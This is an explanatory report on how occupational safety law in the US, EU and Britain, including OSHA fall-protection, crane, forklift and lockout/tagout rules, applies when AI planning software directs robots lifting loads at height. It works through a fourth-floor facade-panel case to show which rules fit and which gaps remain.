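# Workplace safety law and autonomous robots: how occupational hazard rules could govern AI-directed physical work

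## How workplace safety law works and where an AI-directed robot meets it

Workplace safety law, also called occupational safety and health law, is meant to prevent injury, illness and death at work. Legislators wrote most of it with an employer, a worker and a worker-operated machine in mind. But in a warehouse or on a building site, artificial intelligence software, called the planner, can now decide which load a robot will lift, by which route and in what order, while no human operator chooses the individual movements. If the planner sends a steel beam over the heads of a crew, somebody should have prevented it, and the first step is to establish who had that duty to the crew.

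### Who owes what to whom

The main US workplace safety statute is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. Under the United States Code's *Duties of employers and employees* (2021), employers must provide work and a workplace free of "recognized hazards" that kill or seriously injure their employees, or are likely to. Lawyers call this the general duty clause. Employers must also comply with the specific standards that OSHA issues, and employees must follow the standards and rules that apply to their own conduct.

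A robot cannot violate the Act because it is not a person, employer or employee under the Act's definitions. OSHA's *Definitions*, the agency's copy of section 3 of the Act, defines a "person" as an individual or an organization such as a partnership or corporation, an "employer" as a person in business who has employees, and an "employee" as someone who works in that employer's business. An inspector therefore examines what the employer did about the planner's decisions.

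As an employer, the robot's manufacturer must protect its own staff under the Act, but the general duty clause does not require it to protect a customer's workers. Its responsibility to those workers comes mostly from product liability law, which works through lawsuits after an injury.

European Union law has separate rules for employers and manufacturers. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), known as the Framework Directive, sets the basic duty for employers, who must "ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to the work". This duty is not limited to recognized hazards, and neither hiring outside safety experts nor the workers' own obligations relieves the employer of it. Member states may limit an employer's responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control. An employer might invoke this exception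 when an AI planner makes a robot do something unexpected, but it would be hard to argue that the behavior was unforeseeable if the employer bought the robot to make its own decisions.

The same directive also sets several narrower duties that matter once an AI planner is in use on site. The employer must hold a written or otherwise available assessment of the risks, consult workers or their representatives when planning and introducing new technology, and train each worker when the technology is introduced. Where several companies share a workplace, they must coordinate their precautions and inform one another of the risks. This duty to coordinate and inform could matter a great deal on a building site, where one contractor's robot may well be lifting loads over another contractor's crew.

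A second directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), sets employers' duties for "work equipment", meaning any machine, apparatus, tool or installation used at work, which plainly includes robots. Employers must choose equipment that suits the job and the site, make sure it complies with applicable product law, and keep it compliant through maintenance. If its safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it after assembly at each new site. It must also have a special inspection after any event that could have made it unsafe, such as modification work. The drafters had little reason in 2009 to consider whether an overnight update to a robot's planning software counts as modification work.

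Product law sets the manufacturer's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to design and build machinery to meet a list of essential health and safety requirements before selling it. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a contractor that assembles its own robot would have a manufacturer's duties as well as an employer's. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The regulation binds companies directly, whereas member states must first write a directive into their national law.

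### How the US system works in practice

OSHA's standards are in the Code of Federal Regulations, the collected rules of US federal agencies. Part 1910 covers general industry and Part 1926 covers construction. Where no standard addresses a serious hazard, OSHA can use the general duty clause, but it has to prove several elements to win the case.

OSHA enforces both duties through inspections. The Act lets its officers enter any place where employees work, including construction sites, and inspect the machines and equipment there, according to OSHA's *Inspections, Investigations, and Recordkeeping*. A 2016 OSHA fact sheet explains that officers normally arrive without notice, though the employer may insist on a warrant. They walk through the site, talk privately with some of the employees and review the injury records. Because OSHA has about 7 million worksites under its jurisdiction, it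 sets priorities in this order: imminent dangers, severe injuries, workers' complaints, referrals, inspections aimed at high-hazard industries and follow-up visits. Employers must report a work-related death within 8 hours, and an inpatient hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours.

Much of safety enforcement depends on a visible hazard or an injury that has already happened. An inspector can spot a missing machine guard on any visit, but a planner that makes a dangerous choice once in ten thousand lifts would look safe during a walkthrough. The inspector would have to know to ask for its logs.

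If the inspector finds a violation, the employer receives a citation. Under section 9 of the Act, reproduced in OSHA's *Citations*, the citation must describe the violation specifically, refer to the provision at issue, and set a reasonable time for correcting the problem. OSHA has six months from the violation to issue the citation, and the employer then has 15 working days to contest it before an independent review commission. Because the citation must refer to a provision, an inspector who objects to what a robot's planner did must still find a rule that the employer broke.

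Safety rules and the agency that enforces them can also differ by state. OSHA's *State Plans* lists 22 states and territories that run their own approved programs for both private and public workers, including California, Michigan and Washington. Another six states and the US Virgin Islands run programs for state and local government workers only. Each program must be at least as effective as the federal one and may be stricter. A contractor that moves a robot from Texas to California therefore comes under a state agency instead of federal OSHA, and that agency could adopt a rule on robots without waiting for a federal one.

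### What OSHA has on robots

Federal OSHA has no such rule. In OSHA's *Robotics*, the agency's page on the subject, it states that there are currently no specific OSHA standards for the robotics industry. It points employers instead to general standards, all from Part 1910:

| Part 1910 subpart | Standards on OSHA's robotics page |
|---|---|
| D, Walking-working surfaces | 1910.22, general requirements |
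| G, Occupational health and environmental control | 1910.95, noise exposure |
| I, Personal protective equipment | the subpart as a whole |
| J, General environmental controls | 1910.147, control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout) |
| O, Machinery and machine guarding | 1910.211, definitions; 1910.212, general requirements for all machines; 1910.213, woodworking machinery; 1910.215, abrasive wheels; 1910.216, mills and calenders for rubber and plastics; 1910.217, mechanical power presses |
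| S, Electrical | the subpart as a whole |

Lockout/tagout is the practice of cutting off a machine's energy and securing the switch so that nobody can start it while someone is working inside. It bears directly on robots, as do the general guarding requirements. The woodworking and power press standards are less relevant and mainly reflect the machines the rule-writers had in mind. The list omits the construction standards, which still bind a contractor that uses a robot on a building site.

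After the regulations, OSHA lists a longer set of consensus standards, which are technical standards that industry, labor and government experts write together. They are voluntary unless a law adopts them. The leading example for robots is ISO 10218, an international standard on industrial robot safety, whose US version is R15.06. OSHA warns that the listed documents are not OSHA regulations, and its page still refers to the 2012 edition of R15.06, which adopts the 2011 text of ISO 10218. NIOSH's *Center for Occupational Robotics Research* reports that OSHA has also worked with a robotics trade association and the government's safety researchers to update the robot chapter of its technical manual, but the manual is guidance too.

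In Europe the same standard has more legal weight. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 to the Commission's official list under the outgoing machinery directive. If a manufacturer follows a listed standard, its machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The list lapses with the directive on 20 January 2027. Consensus standards can also become binding rules, as many did in the United States. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2016), Part 1910 consists of national consensus standards and existing federal standards that Congress had told the Secretary of Labor to adopt.

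### Specification rules and performance rules

Whatever their legal force, safety rules come in two broad styles. A specification rule requires a specific measure or method. For example, an annex to the European Parliament and Council's 2009 directive requires work equipment to have a stop control that takes priority over the start controls. An inspector can check this by pressing the start and stop buttons.

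A performance rule sets a required result and leaves the method to the employer or manufacturer. Under the same annex, control systems "must be safe", and whoever chooses them must allow for the failures and faults expected in the planned use. Fitting a particular button does not prove that a control system meets this rule. EU machinery law relies heavily on performance rules. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal for new machinery rules describes the existing directive as deliberately neutral about technology, with the choice of technical solution left to manufacturers.

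Specification rules and performance rules both cause problems for a planner. A programmer can code a fixed distance or a required sequence fairly directly, but a specification written for a human operator may make little sense for a robot. A performance rule stays useful longer because it applies to machines that nobody had thought of when it was written, but whoever or whatever applies it must make the difficult judgment of what is safe enough in the situation at hand.

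### The hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists have a settled view of which protections to try first. In NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, ranks five kinds of action by their general effectiveness:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. If a crew assembles a roof section on the ground, nobody has to assemble it at the edge of a roof.
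2. Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with something safer, such as a lighter panel in place of a heavy one.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from the worker, as a fence around a robot does.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter a dangerous area.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a hard hat, reduces the exposure that remains.

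The controls are ranked in this order because the top three work without much human action, while the bottom two demand constant effort from workers and supervisors, who get tired and distracted. NIOSH adds that the best engineering controls are part of the original design and prevent users from interfering with them. European employers are legally required to follow a similar order. The Council of the European Communities set out principles that begin with avoiding risks, move through combating them at source and replacing the dangerous with the less dangerous, put collective protection ahead of individual protection, and end with instructions to workers.

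An AI-directed robot does not fit neatly into any one level of the hierarchy of controls. Sending a robot up a tower in place of a person eliminates that person's risk of falling. It also puts a heavy moving machine near everyone else, so NIOSH's advice to compare a substitute's new risks with the old ones seems right here. The planning software is harder to classify. If it postpones a lift until the crew below has gone to lunch, that looks like an administrative control, because the load is as heavy as ever and only the timing has changed. But administrative controls usually rank low because they rely on people, such as a tired supervisor, and that reason does not quite apply when software does the scheduling. The concern is instead how often the software gets the timing wrong, which the hierarchy was not designed to assess.

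### The layers of a robot, and where a rule could act

A robot lifting a pallet of bricks onto a scaffold while two bricklayers work nearby can be divided into a planner, a motion controller and a safety-rated control. The planner decides to lift this pallet now and bring it in from the east side. The motion controller turns that decision into a path and a speed, and sends commands to the motors many times a second. The safety-rated control is separate from both. It is a tested control function whose failure rate must stay below a stated limit. Here it is a protective stop, which halts the arm if a scanner detects a person too close to it, even if the plan calls for it to keep moving.

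A legal rule could apply to any of these layers. The European duty to avoid risks applies to the planner, which could wait until the bricklayers have moved or choose the west side. The annex to the 2009 directive has examples of rules for the other two layers, although it applies only where product law does not already cover the machine. For the motion controller, the annex requires a deliberate action on a control before any significant change in speed that could endanger workers. It exempts the normal operating cycle of an automatic device, but it is not obvious where that cycle ends when a planner is in charge. The annex also requires guards or devices that keep people out of danger zones or halt dangerous parts before people reach them, which describes the protective stop almost exactly.

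The safety-rated controls and the planner cannot simply replace each other. A protective stop can keep the arm from hitting a bricklayer, but if the pallet is already hanging over someone's head, stopping leaves it there, and only a better plan would have kept it away. A safety-rated control is worth trusting because it has a stated failure rate, which the planner usually lacks.

### Four views of where the constraint should sit

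People who agree that the bricklayers need protection can still disagree about where to put the legal constraint. One view is that employers' existing duties are enough, because an employer that puts a robot to work is already responsible for the hazards the robot brings. Another is that regulators should write new workplace rules for robots, since standards for presses and grinding wheels leave employers and inspectors unsure what robots require. A third would put the constraint in the machine, as safety-rated controls tested and certified before sale. A fourth would put it in the planning software, which would check each plan before the robot moves and reject any that breaks a safety rule.

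## What the rules on heights and heavy loads require when a robot does the work

How much new law is needed for robots depends partly on how well existing rules on heights and heavy loads cover them. In the United States, most of these are specification rules with exact numbers. The height rules protect employees from falling and seldom mention machines, so they apply in much the same way with or without a robot. The load rules rely far more on a human operator, and several of their provisions fit AI-directed machines badly.

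### Edges, guardrails and fall arrest

In construction, OSHA's *Duty to have fall protection* (29 CFR 1926.501) requires an employer to protect each employee on a surface with an unprotected edge 6 feet (1.8 m) or more above a lower level. The employer may use a guardrail, a safety net or a personal fall arrest system, which is a harness connected to an anchor. In general industry, which includes warehouses and factories, section 1910.28 sets the threshold at 4 feet (1.2 m) and also allows travel restraint, a tether too short for the worker to go over the edge. On a construction site, the duty still applies when the employee stands well back from the edge, and J. J. Keller's *Mitigate the dangers of unprotected sides and edges*, a compliance publisher's guide, advises that no distance from an open edge is safe without protection.

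Employers owe these duties to employees, so a robot working alone triggers none of them. If a contractor sends a robot to drill holes beside an open slab edge and keeps everyone off that floor, the contractor needs no guardrail there. Once a technician walks over to free a jammed drill bit, the whole duty applies. Much of the appeal of such machines is that they keep people away from edges and ladders. *Tripody* (Kindle, Raczy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a new ceiling-drilling robot, notes that falls accounted for 39% of construction workers' deaths in 2023. But somebody still has to bring the robot in, refill it and deal with its faults, and that person needs the same protection as a human driller.

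Section 1926.502 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the technical criteria for fall protection (eCFR, *Fall Protection*, 2026). The top of a guardrail must be 42 inches (1.1 m) above the floor, plus or minus 3 inches, and must withstand a push of 200 pounds. A fall arrest system must not let the worker fall freely for more than 6 feet or hit a lower level, and its anchor must normally hold 5,000 pounds for each person attached. None of these criteria depends on there being an operator, but the numbers suit a human body. Commercial ceiling-drilling robots typically weigh more than 500 kg, according to Kindle and colleagues. A machine that heavy could roll through a guardrail that meets the rule.

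The robot needs no harness, but it can fall on someone. The nearest rule is section 1926.501(c), on falling objects, which requires hard hats for exposed employees and one further measure. The employer can put up toeboards, screens or guardrails, build a canopy, or barricade the area below and keep employees out of it. With a canopy or a barricade, the employer must also keep objects far enough from the edge that they would not go over if "accidentally displaced". A robot is presumably an object under this rule, though the drafters probably had bricks and tools in mind. A toeboard has to be only 3.5 inches high and withstand 50 pounds, and a hard hat would not protect someone from a falling 500 kg machine. Keeping the robot back from the edge is more useful, but the right distance is harder to set. A few feet is enough for a stack of bricks, but a robot drives itself, so the distance depends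 on its speed, its brakes and the route its planner chooses.

The height rules do address machines on low-slope roofs. An employer may mark off the edge with a warning line, which must normally stand at least 6 feet back, or at least 10 feet back at any edge that mechanical equipment is driving toward or away from. The employer may also use a safety monitor, a competent person who watches the roofers and warns them of danger, but may not use mechanical equipment in the same area. These limits are sensible for a roofing robot, but they would not apply to one on legs because the definition of mechanical equipment covers only wheeled equipment.

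The general industry and construction rules each have a paragraph on hoist areas, where workers take in loads at an edge, and both apply regardless of what does the lifting. In general industry, according to eCFR, the employer can choose a guardrail, fall arrest or travel restraint. If someone removes part of the guardrail and a worker has to lean out through the gap, the employer must use fall arrest. The construction rule is nearly the same, but it starts at 6 feet and does not offer travel restraint.

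### Loads, swinging arms and power lines

The construction rules on cranes, in Subpart CC of Part 1926, apply to power-operated equipment that can "hoist, lower and horizontally move a suspended load" (OSHA, *Cranes and Derricks in Construction*, 2015). A robot with a boom, a winch and a hook meets this definition, because the definition depends on what the machine can do. It is less clear whether a robot that holds a panel in a rigid suction gripper meets it, because the panel does not obviously hang from anything.

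OSHA's *Keeping clear of the load*, section 1926.1425, requires hoisting routes that minimize employees' exposure to the load, where such routes are available. This is probably the easiest crane rule to apply to a planner, since the planner chooses routes and the requirement does not mention an operator. The section also limits who may be in the fall zone, the area where a suspended load could foreseeably land in an accident. While the operator is holding a load still, the only employees allowed there are those hooking, unhooking or guiding the load, attaching it to a structure for the first time, or operating a concrete hopper or bucket. When a load is landing, only the employees needed to receive it may be there.

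The general industry rules are less detailed. J. J. Keller (2026) points to two standards, 1910.179 on overhead cranes and 1910.184 on slings, that keep employees from working or walking under a hoisted load. OSHA sets no minimum distance from the load, so the employer has to work one out from the load's type, weight, possible swing and direction of travel. A warehouse that installs a lifting robot therefore has to choose the distance that the robot's planner will use.

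A crane can also hit people with its own body as it turns. Section 1926.1424, in eCFR's *29 CFR Part 1926 Subpart CC* (2026), applies where a rotating superstructure could foreseeably strike an employee or crush one against something. The employer must train the workers nearby and mark the danger area with barriers or warning lines, or with signs if barriers are not feasible. These measures work equally well around a robot. The section also requires someone to tell the operator before an employee enters a part of the area that the operator cannot see, and the operator must not turn the machine until told that the employee is safe. This requirement is harder to transfer because an AI-directed robot would need some way to receive those messages and act on them.

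The power-line rule, section 1926.1408, covers lines of up to 350 kilovolts (kV). The employer first defines a work zone. It then determines whether any part of the machine or load could come within 20 feet of a line if the machine worked at its maximum radius anywhere in that zone. If so, the employer has three options:

- have the utility de-energize and ground the line;
- keep everything at least 20 feet away;
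- find out the voltage and keep the clearance that the rule sets for it, which is 10 feet up to 50 kV, 15 feet up to 200 kV and 20 feet up to 350 kV.

The rule depends on where the machine could reach, so an employer cannot avoid it by showing that the planned movements stay well clear of the power line. If the line stays live, the employer must hold a planning meeting with the operator and crew and add at least one safeguard from a list. The options include a human spotter and a device that automatically limits the machine's range, which a robot could use without an operator.

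### When nobody is at the controls

Other parts of Subpart CC depend entirely on the operator. Section 1926.1427 requires the employer to ensure that each operator has training, a certificate or license, and an evaluation. OSHA's *Cranes and Derricks in Construction* (2018) proposed changes to these qualifications, and OSHA issued the final rule in November 2018. Certification involves written and practical tests, which only a person can take. Section 1926.1417 forbids the operator from leaving the controls while a load is suspended and requires the operator to obey a stop signal from anyone. Section 1926.1418 gives the operator authority to refuse a load whenever there is a safety concern, until a qualified person has resolved it.

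Subpart CC defines an operator as a person who is operating the equipment. When an AI planner directs the work, that could mean the person who starts and supervises the robot. This person would then need a certificate and would have to stay at the controls for each lift, so one supervisor could hardly run five robots at once. The definition could also mean that the robot has no operator. In that case, the certification duty would apply to nobody, since it covers "each operator", and the rule about staying at the controls would have no effect. The text does not settle which interpretation is correct, but the first seems more likely to prevail, because it would be strange if a contractor could avoid these safeguards by removing the person they depend on.

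The main prohibition in the fall-zone rule applies "while the operator is not moving a suspended load". If there is no operator, that condition is always true, so the prohibition covers moving loads as well as stationary ones. Taken literally, the lack of an operator tightens the fall-zone rule, even though it loosens the rules on certification and attendance.

Forklifts raise the same problem in general industry. Section 1910.178 covers powered industrial trucks, and some of its rules can apply without a driver, such as the rules that nobody may stand or pass under the raised part of a truck and that the load must be within the truck's rated capacity. But the section also treats a truck as unattended once its operator is 25 feet or more away, even if the truck is still in view. An unattended truck must have its forks fully lowered, its power off and its brakes set. If the operator of a driverless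 truck is a supervisor in a control room, the truck is unattended whenever it works, so it should not be moving.

OSHA is unlikely to want that result, because it has proposed a design standard for driverless trucks. The training rule has also become easier to reconcile with driverless trucks. The original 1971 text allowed "only trained and authorized operators" to operate a truck, which on its face excludes software (OSHA 1998). The current text requires the employer to ensure that each operator is competent. A truck with no operator does not clearly break that rule, but the rule does nothing to make the truck safe.

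### A facade panel at a fourth-floor opening

Suppose that a mobile robot stands on the ground beside a concrete-framed building. It has a telescopic boom, a hook and a rated capacity of 1,500 kg. It is to lift a 120 kg (265-pound) facade panel to an opening on the fourth floor, about 30 feet up, where the crew has removed the guardrail. One worker will lean out to guide the panel while another fixes it to the building. A power line runs along the street, and an AI planner chooses when to lift and by which route. These are the main height and load rules that apply:

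| Rule | Facts it depends on | What it requires here | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926.501(b)(3), hoist areas | A drop of 6 feet or more; a missing guardrail; a worker who must lean out | Fall arrest for the worker who leans out and, with the guardrail gone, for the other worker too | None in this paragraph |
| 1926.501(b)(14), wall openings | The outside bottom edge is 6 feet or more up; the inside bottom edge is less than 39 inches above the floor | A guardrail, net or fall arrest; the harnesses above are enough | None in this paragraph |
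| 1926.502(d), fall arrest | Strength and position of the anchor; length of the line | A 5,000-pound anchor per worker, separate from guardrails and hoists; a line that reaches only to the floor edge; prompt rescue after a fall | A weaker anchor in a system that a qualified person supervises, with a safety factor of two |
| 1926.502(b)(10), openings between lifts | Whether hoisting is under way | A chain, gate or removable rail across the gap when it is not | The gap may stay open during hoisting |
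| 1926.501(c), falling objects | Employees below who could be hit by tools or fixings | Hard hats, plus a barricade or one of the other measures | A choice of measures, but no exemption |
| 1926.1425(a), hoisting route | Where employees are; which routes are possible | The route that exposes employees least | Only where available and consistent with public safety |
| 1926.1425(b) to (d), fall zone | Where the panel could land; what each person is doing; whether the panel is still or landing | Everyone else out of the zone | Workers guiding, first attaching or receiving the panel |
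| 1926.1424, swing radius | Whether the turning body could strike or crush someone | Barriers and training | Signs and training where barriers are not feasible |
| 1926.1408, power lines | Maximum reach; distance to the line; voltage | One of the three options described above | No clearance needed once the line is de-energized and grounded |
| 1926.1419, signals | Whether the operator can see the load's path and landing point | A signal person if not | Not needed with a full view, unless the operator or site conditions call for one |
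| 1926.1417 and 1427, operator | Who counts as the operator; rated capacity | A certified operator who stays at the controls | Lighter machines; a narrow exception for leaving the controls |
| 1926.1402 and 1412, ground and inspection | Firmness and slope of the ground; condition of the machine | Adequate support; a competent person's inspection each shift | Mats or other supports may make up for poor ground |

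The two workers at the opening need harnesses whatever the robot does. Whether they are also in the fall zone depends on how the panel hangs. If it could tip or drop onto them, they may stay only because one is guiding it and the other is attaching it for the first time. J. J. Keller's *Keeping clear of the load* (2023) reproduces the paragraph that introduces the conditions on this exception. The panel must be rigged by a qualified rigger so that it cannot shift unintentionally, using hooks with self-closing latches or an equivalent. Oregon OSHA, the state's safety agency, instructs inspectors in a checklist to verify that a qualified rigger did this work and to ask how the crew knew the load's weight.

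The exception covers particular tasks, so it can end while the worker stays in the same place. Once the panel is attached, a worker who returns to seal the joints is no longer making the first attachment, and should not be there if the hook still holds a partly suspended panel overhead. A planner therefore cannot apply the rule using only a count of the people near the opening. Any translation of the rule into logic would also have to include what each person is doing.

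The robot must also hold the panel still, perhaps for ten minutes, while the second worker tightens the bolts. A supervisor operating the robot could not go and start another one during that time, because the exception for leaving the controls would require the operator to stay next to the machine with no other duties. The exception also requires everyone to leave the fall zone, including people who could normally be there to guide or attach the load. So if the two workers are in the fall zone, an operator must stay at the controls for as long as they are fixing the panel. An AI planner cannot fill that role if an operator has to be a person.

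Several of the facts in the table can change between the plan and the lift. A worker may unclip to fetch a drill, or another contractor's crew may walk through a gap in the barricade. If the planner postpones the panel and lifts something on the other side of the building first, hoisting at this opening has arguably stopped, and somebody has to put the chain back across it. The planner could use a camera to see that the chain is missing, but it would need a person or a record to confirm that an anchor will hold 5,000 pounds.

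A robot lifting a 120 kg panel could be small enough to come under section 1926.1441, which sets lighter duties for equipment with a rated capacity of 2,000 pounds (907 kg) or less. The power-line, signal and fall-zone rules still apply, except for the requirement to use a qualified rigger. The certification requirements, the swing-radius section and the rule about staying at the controls do not. Instead, the employer must train the operator and follow the manufacturer's operating procedures, so whether anyone has to watch the robot lift may depend on its manual.

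If the robot uses a suction gripper and OSHA does not regard the panel as a suspended load, none of the crane rules apply, including the one that keeps people out from under the panel. The employer would still have to protect the crew at the opening and guard against falling objects, and the rules on general construction equipment would require the machine to stay at least 10 feet from live power lines of up to 50 kV. For other hazards, OSHA would have to rely mainly on the general duty clause. This is probably the most serious gap in the load rules, because a panel dropped by a gripper is just as dangerous as one dropped from a hook.

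The rules also depend on the type of construction. If the panel were precast concrete, the employer could replace the usual fall protection with a written fall protection plan, but only after showing that the usual systems were infeasible or created a greater hazard. OSHA presumes that at least one of those systems will work. If the crew were installing the panel as part of steel erection, separate rules would apply, which generally require fall protection above 15 feet. At 30 feet, the workers would need protection in either case.

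Instead of working from the ground, a contractor might use a smaller robot on the fourth floor, but that robot may itself have to be lifted there. Kindle and colleagues note that existing ceiling robots need a crane on site to position them. Subpart CC would apply in full to that lift, which would involve an ordinary crane and operator. Two people can carry their own 33 kg robot. But it extends to 3.4 m on a narrow base, so its designers limit its sideways movement and acceleration to keep it from tipping over, and they assume a firm, roughly flat floor. Section 1926.501(a)(2) requires the employer to check that a floor can support its employees safely. If a heavy robot is standing beside them, a sensible check has to include the robot's weight.

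### How British law differs

British law handles some of these problems better. The Work at Height Regulations 2005 apply at any height from which a fall could cause injury, and they require employers to avoid work at height where that is reasonably practicable. If a robot could reasonably fit the panel without anyone standing at the opening, a British employer would have to seriously consider that option, whereas an American one can comply with section 1926.501 by giving both workers harnesses. When a guardrail has to be removed for a task, the British regulations allow the work only with effective substitute measures in place.

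The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 cover any work equipment that lifts or lowers loads. They have no 2,000-pound threshold, and they apply whether the panel hangs from a hook or sits in a gripper. The employer must ensure that a competent person plans every lifting operation properly and that the lift has appropriate supervision. In Britain, a competent person is broadly someone with enough knowledge and experience for the job. The American crane rules require a person at the controls, but the British rules also require a person to do the planning, which is the job the AI system takes over. A British contractor could presumably use the software as a tool as long as a competent person adopted the plan as their own, though that person might not catch a bad plan.

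### Where the crane and forklift rulemakings stand

OSHA is revising its crane standard, though not to address robots. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported in September of that year that OSHA had moved the rulemaking to long-term actions. It returned in the agenda of July 3, 2026, with a proposed rule targeted for November 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Even if OSHA meets that date, it will have to take comments and issue a final rule before the standard changes.

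OSHA describes the amendments as deregulatory in its summary, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *OSHA Construction Agency Rule List* (2026). They would correct the voltage references for power lines, add four missing definitions and clarify an exclusion for articulating cranes. None of the listed changes deals with equipment without an operator. Troy Clark, who heads a group of crane safety and training companies, describes the changes as housekeeping in Crane Hot Line's *Paying Attention* and expects little disruption for competent employers.

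One of the amendments could still affect robots. The crane standard currently covers forklifts that carry a suspended load with a winch or hook. OSHA would limit this to forklifts with both a winch and a boom. The crane rules, including their fall-zone protections, would then no longer apply to a driverless forklift carrying a panel from a hook under its forks.

Seattle DJC's *Help shape crane rules* reported in November 2026 that Washington State's labor department was holding meetings with interested parties on new rules for construction cranes. Federal OSHA has an open proposal on its general industry height rules, *Walking-Working Surfaces* (2026), but it concerns a deadline for fixed ladders, not open edges or hoist areas.

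The forklift rulemaking is more relevant to robots, but it has stalled. OSHA's current rule requires new trucks to meet a design standard from 1969. OSHA's *Powered Industrial Trucks Design Standard Update* (2022) proposed that new driverless trucks meet ANSI/ITSDF B56.5-2019, a consensus standard written for driverless vehicles and the systems they belong to. Employers could also use a truck of another design if they could show it was at least as protective. The change would cover only design and construction. On building sites, the 1969 standard would still govern how the trucks are operated.

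Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that the July 2026 agenda moved this proposal to long-term actions. J. J. Keller explains that OSHA does not expect to act on such items within 12 months. The same list includes a broader review of the forklift standards, which OSHA began in 2019 with *Powered Industrial Trucks; Request for information*. A company that buys a driverless forklift today is still legally subject to a design standard from 1969, although OSHA acknowledges that manufacturers typically build to more recent editions.

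## The case that employers' existing duties are enough

The general duty clause is almost as old as the 1969 forklift standard, but it has aged better because it refers only to hazards, not to forks, masts or drivers. That is a fair argument for safety law that does not name machines. Under the clause, an employer that puts an AI-directed robot to work must protect its employees from the robot's recognized serious hazards from the first day, even if OSHA has not yet written a rule for it.

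The employer is also usually the one who can reduce the danger. It decides whether to buy the robot, where to run it, who works beside it and whether to switch it off after a near miss. The manufacturer cannot know that a contractor will run the robot under an occupied scaffold. An employer also gains little by pointing out that the planning software chose the route, because the software has no legal duties of its own.

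Several other duties work the same way. OSHA's construction rules require competent persons to inspect the site and its equipment frequently, and require employers to teach each employee to recognize and avoid unsafe conditions. California goes further by requiring employers to have a written injury prevention program and to inspect again whenever they introduce equipment that creates a new hazard, as a lifting robot almost certainly would.

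On shared sites, though, the employer responsible for a crew's safety may have no say in what a nearby robot does. If one contractor's robot lifts loads over another contractor's crew, the general duty clause makes the crew's own employer responsible for them.

### What OSHA has to prove

Courts have turned the general duty clause into a four-part test. OSHA must show that:

1. a condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard to employees;
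2. the employer or its industry recognized the hazard;
3. the hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
4. a feasible means existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

OSHA must also prove that the employer knew of the violation or should have known.

The third part is easier to meet than it sounds, because OSHA has to show only that an accident would be likely to cause serious harm, not that an accident was likely. A planner that swings a beam over a crew once in ten thousand lifts would still meet it, because a beam that fell on the crew would be likely to kill someone.

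Cases tend to fail on the fourth part. In the leading decision, *National Realty* (1973), a foreman had died while riding on the running board of a front-end loader that went off a ramp and toppled over. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted that such riding was a recognized hazard but threw out the citation because OSHA had not shown what more the company should have done to stop people from riding on its machines. According to Mancomm's *State of Compliance* (2026), a compliance publisher's briefing, the independent review commission vacated a citation against Americold Logistics as recently as March 2026, partly because OSHA had not been specific enough about a feasible remedy. In a robot case, the agency would have to name a measure, such as a lower speed near the packing stations, and show that it would have made a real difference.

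### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence

Much of the proof can come from consensus standards, especially ANSI/A3 R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218. An inspector cannot cite an employer for violating that standard, but a new standard of this kind can still shape how employers identify hazards, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Regulatory Updates in 2027* (2026).

Suppose a worker walks through the unfenced side of an area where a robot stacks pallets, and the arm crushes him. OSHA can use R15.06 to show that the industry recognized the hazard, because robot makers and users helped write the standard and it treats a person entering the robot's space as a danger to guard against. OSHA's manual for its inspectors accepts this kind of evidence if the relevant industry took part in the drafting. OSHA can also use the standard to show that protection was feasible, since it describes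 safeguards that practitioners consider workable. The employer would have a good defense if it had a different safeguard that worked as well.

OSHA's robotics page lists two companion documents to R15.06. One sets out the responsibilities of robot users, and the other explains how to take the 2012 edition into account for existing robot systems. These documents weaken another argument the employer might make, that R15.06 concerns only manufacturers or new installations.

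This kind of proof is weaker outside the factory. OSHA notes on the same page that ISO 10218 does not apply to non-industrial robots, although its principles may be useful for them. OSHA lists no standard specific to mobile robots, though the industry has one, R15.08. For a drilling robot on a building site, OSHA would probably need to combine several documents with expert testimony and the manufacturer's warnings.

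### Guarding and lockout in a robot cell

OSHA does not have to meet the four-part test where a specific standard applies, and two general industry standards fit a robot cell well. A robot cell is an enclosed area where a robot works, typically behind a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it.

Section 1910.212, on machine guarding, requires at least one method of protecting the operator and other employees in the machine area, such as barrier guards or electronic safety devices. The fence and gate meet this requirement whatever plan the AI system produces. The system could stack the boxes in a different order every hour without making anyone outside the fence less safe.

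Section 1910.147, on lockout/tagout, applies when someone services the machine. If a box jams in the gripper, the technician must shut the robot down in an orderly way, open a disconnect switch and lock it. The technician then releases or blocks any stored energy, such as air pressure or the weight of a raised arm, and verifies that the machine is isolated before reaching in. The lock must go on a device that physically interrupts the energy. Push buttons and selector switches do not count, so a command telling the planner to wait would not count either. The standard, which OSHA issued in 1989, already forbids what is probably the most tempting shortcut with an AI-directed robot, which is to trust the software to stay paused.

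The standard is harder to apply when the work needs power. A technician may have to stand near a moving gripper to see why it keeps dropping boxes. The standard allows temporary power for testing or positioning, but the employer must first clear people from the area. It also exempts minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production, as long as other measures protect the worker effectively. Clearing the same jam ten times a shift might qualify, but fewer of these interventions will look routine if the planner handles each item differently.

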